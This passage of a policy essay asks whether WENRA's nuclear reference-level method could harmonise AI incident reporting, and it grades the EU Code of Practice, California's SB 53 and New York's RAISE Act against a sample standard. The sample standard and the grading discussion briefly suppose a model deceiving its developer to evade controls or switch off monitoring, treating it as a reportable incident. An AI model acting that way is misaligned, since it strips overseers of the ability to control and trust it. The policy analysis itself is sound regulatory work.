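Canada is the only member on both lists. A government that has not signed does not necessarily object, particularly as both texts remained open to new signatories. Still, the countries that test models together are not yet the same as those promising common standards, and the European Commission, which can fine companies, is not listed among the signatories in Paris.

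## Could AI regulators use the same method?

Incident reporting is a good subject for testing WENRA's method on AI, because the European Union, California and New York already have rules on it. All three expect the developers of the most advanced models to tell a public authority soon after a serious incident, but they define such incidents differently and set different deadlines.

The EU's rules come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the text. California's rules come from state law SB 53, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the version enacted that month. New York's come from the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its reporting duties are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and its definitions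 are in the Senate's *S. 8828*.

### A sample reference level

The reference level below is an illustration, and no regulator has proposed it. Like the levels in WENRA's pilot study, it is based on the better existing rules.

1. The developer of a frontier model shall report every serious incident involving the model to a public authority named in law.
2. Serious incidents shall include any death, serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to which the model directly or indirectly led. They shall also include theft of the model's weights, even if nobody is hurt, and any case outside a test in which the model deceives its developer to get around controls and so shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.
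3. The developer shall report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a serious incident has happened, and within 24 hours if it puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
4. The developer shall update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and shall explain the causes in a final report within 60 days after that.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The list of harms and the final report come from the EU's Code, and the 72 hours come from New York. The clause on deception comes from the two American laws, which define incidents identically.

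### Grading the three sets of rules

The table uses WENRA's grades: A for rules that meet the level, B for a justified difference and C for a gap to close.

| Part of the sample level | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who reports, and to whom | Providers of the most advanced models, to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities: **A** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to the Office of Emergency Services: **A** | The same developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services: **A** |
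| 2. What counts | All the listed harms and stolen weights, but not deception: **C** | Deception, but stolen weights only if someone is hurt, and few of the smaller harms: **C** | As in California: **C** |
| 3. How fast | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm: **C** | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger: **C** | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger: **A** |
| 4. Follow-up | Updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days: **A** | Optional amended report: **C** | Optional amended report: **C** |

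None of the three meets every part of the level. Under the rules in the second row, if thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a company following the Code would have five days to report it, while neither American law would require a report. If a model deceived its developer to switch off monitoring, and this revealed a much greater risk of catastrophe, the developer would have to report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. The Code has no deadline for such a case unless it also causes one of the listed harms.

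A single death after a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice would count under the Code but probably not in California or New York. The American definition covers deception, stolen weights and loss of control, but otherwise only harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying over $1 billion of property in one incident.

A panel of regulators might dispute some of these grades. The EU could ask for a B on timing, because it allows only two days when a model disrupts critical infrastructure, and because the ten days it allows after a death give the company time to establish what happened. A C still seems right, because the Code lets a company send a first report with gaps as long as it records them, so the company doesn't need ten days to send one.

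The Code's legal status is harder to judge, because WENRA counted official guidance but not voluntary agreements, and the Code has features of both. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Yet a company can decline to sign and show compliance by other means. The table treats the Code as guidance. A panel that treated it as a voluntary agreement would lower the EU's grade for follow-up from an A to a C. The A in the first row would stay, because the AI Act itself contains the duty to report.

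New York gets credit for a law that is not yet in force, just as WENRA's members get credit for rules they have published. The same principle helps the EU, where providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Closing the gaps

To meet the sample level, the EU would have to shorten most of the Code's deadlines and require reports of deception. It could add a separate duty to report deception to the Code, or it could amend the AI Act. Widening the Code's definition of a serious incident would not be enough, because the Act's definitions take precedence over the Code's.

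California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change the reporting deadline or the definition of "critical safety incident", since both are written into the law. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, but that requirement doesn't cover this one.

New York's legislature would also have to change the definition. The new office in the Department of Financial Services could deal with follow-up reports without the legislature, because it may issue rules and the law specifically mentions information after an incident. The office is therefore in much the same position as many WENRA members.

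### Objections that a different design could meet

AI testing is much younger than reactor engineering. As Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) explain in *MARLA*, a paper on how authorities can learn from applying the AI Act, there is no agreement on how accurate, robust or unbiased a system must be in a given context to comply. Much of the assessment will therefore depend on expert judgement.

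This makes numerical limits premature, but many of WENRA's levels instead require a company to do something, such as carry out periodic safety reviews. The sample level is of this kind, because a company can report a death without an agreed test of a model's abilities. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that nuclear safety, public health and critical infrastructure all rely on promises to notify others, compatible procedures and standing venues for coordination to prepare for emergencies.

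Mengesha also warns that AI incidents are harder to classify than nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks. For example, psychological harm may build up gradually among vulnerable users, with no obvious day to start a 72-hour clock. Regulators would therefore need some agreement about what must be reported, even if they imposed only a duty to report.

Two regulators can also apply the same duty differently. Buscemi and colleagues give the example of "robustness", which an engineer will try to measure with a benchmark, while a lawyer will think about obligations and the state of the art. WENRA's search for key words would miss this difference. AI regulators could instead all judge the same set of invented incidents and compare whether each would demand a report, and by when. Mengesha proposes a related idea, a public registry where companies and government agencies would file in advance how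 they would respond to particular scenarios.

A reactor stays in one place under one regulator, while a company can train a model in one country and supply it everywhere. This difference strengthens the case for shared levels, because several regulators will often be supervising the same company. New York's law, for example, applies to any frontier model that is developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. A company can deal with the different deadlines by always meeting the shortest, but no jurisdiction has the strictest definition, so the company has to combine the lists itself.

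These regulators would also need to exchange reports, which WENRA's reference levels were not designed for. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. California's law lists only the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as recipients, so the state would probably have to change the law before sending a report to the EU. Exchanging reports matters most for incidents that happen inside a company before it releases a model, because foreign regulators might not otherwise hear about them.

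### Do shared rules drift downwards?

Regulators might agree only on what they all require already, and the history of New York's RAISE Act suggests that this worry is justified. An earlier version on the New York State Senate's website covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Under the final law, incidents must mostly involve actual harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it largely to match California's law. On 27 March 2026 she signed the final version, which adopted some of California's key definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

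But the negotiation that weakened another part of the law left its reporting deadline stricter than California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Hochul had proposed 15 days, and only for incidents that had definitely taken place. Legislators secured a 72-hour deadline that also covers incidents a company reasonably believes have happened.

An AI network would need to choose from the more demanding rules, as WENRA did in its pilot study, and let countries set stricter ones, because making rules consistent does not necessarily make them safer. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), a report with funding from Google.org, Faveri, Shank and colleagues define "regulatory interoperability" as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. They want it to help trade, make it easier for new companies to enter a market and stop companies from shopping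 around for lenient regulators. Weak rules could achieve the first two aims as well as strong ones could, and the third too if every country adopted them.

Companies could reasonably complain about the burden too. Faveri and colleagues point to datasets of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 related international standards, and find that companies are unsure which ones to follow. A shared reference level would help only if countries changed their existing rules to match it, rather than adding it as another set of requirements.

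There is little evidence yet on whether reporting makes AI safer. California already lets developers and members of the public submit reports through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The state must publish anonymised incident summaries every year from 2027, and New York must do the same from 2028. These summaries may show whether the reports lead to useful warnings, but a low number of reports will be hard to interpret because it could mean few incidents or poor reporting.

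### Can the method keep up with AI?

WENRA revises its levels every few years, and members have then taken years to adopt them, but companies replace leading AI models within months. Even Faveri and colleagues' roadmap for governments puts cross-border integration three to five years after the start. Official timetables also slip. Buscemi and colleagues note that the EU has given member states until August 2027, a year longer than planned, to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised testing environments.

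A duty can outlast the models it covers. A 72-hour deadline, for example, will make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's, but a threshold such as California's 10²⁶ operations will probably become outdated sooner, which is why the state reviews it annually. A network of AI regulators could keep its general duties stable and put definitions and thresholds in an annex that members revise at least once a year.

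The method would still be slow. New York had the votes and California's text to copy, yet its law will take effect just over a year after the governor signed it. Despite the speed of AI development, shared levels could still cover reporting, testing duties or internal controls. They probably couldn't cover the specific abilities of current models, because those models would be out of date before most members had adopted the rule. Regulators would also need to be free to act in an emergency without waiting for the network to agree.

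### Objections that could defeat it

The most serious objection is that most AI safety institutes, unlike WENRA's members, cannot set or enforce rules, so better joint tests would not necessarily lead to better rules. Buscemi and colleagues cite Allen's 2025 review of a decade of financial sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Allen found limited evidence that the benefits to those companies had improved the regulatory system as a whole.

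This objection rules out a network made up only of institutes. Such a network could compare rules, but its members have no power to change them, so none would be responsible for fixing a C grade. The alternative is to start with public bodies that do have powers, such as the European Commission and New York's new office, and bring in the institutes as technical advisers. Putting an American state office beside a body that acts for 27 countries would be awkward, and the federal government might object.

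Under both state laws, the state office can at least let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, if the federal standard is "substantially equivalent" or stricter. The office would have to judge whether the two sets of rules match in substance, much as WENRA's panels did. But neither law extends this option to foreign rules, so a company that reports to the EU must still report separately to each state.

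The other potentially fatal objection is that the leading AI companies are concentrated in the United States and China, whereas WENRA began with ten similar regulators that supervised most of western Europe's reactors. A European network would still have some influence over companies that want to sell in Europe. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but the AI Act still applies to models they place on the EU market.

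Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that China would join a network of AI regulators. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, so it rejected it. Chinese officials might take a similar view of reference levels drawn entirely from European and American rules.

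Hatz also describes a more hopeful study by Ding, who examined American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to trust each other, because sharing it could expose sensitive information. Comparing published rules reveals very little, so China could help write the reference levels and take part in the comparisons without opening its laboratories.

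If China stayed out, European and American regulators could still get faster and more comparable reports from the companies they supervise. But they would have no right to a report on an accident at a Chinese developer whose model was never available in their markets, even if the accident caused harm there.
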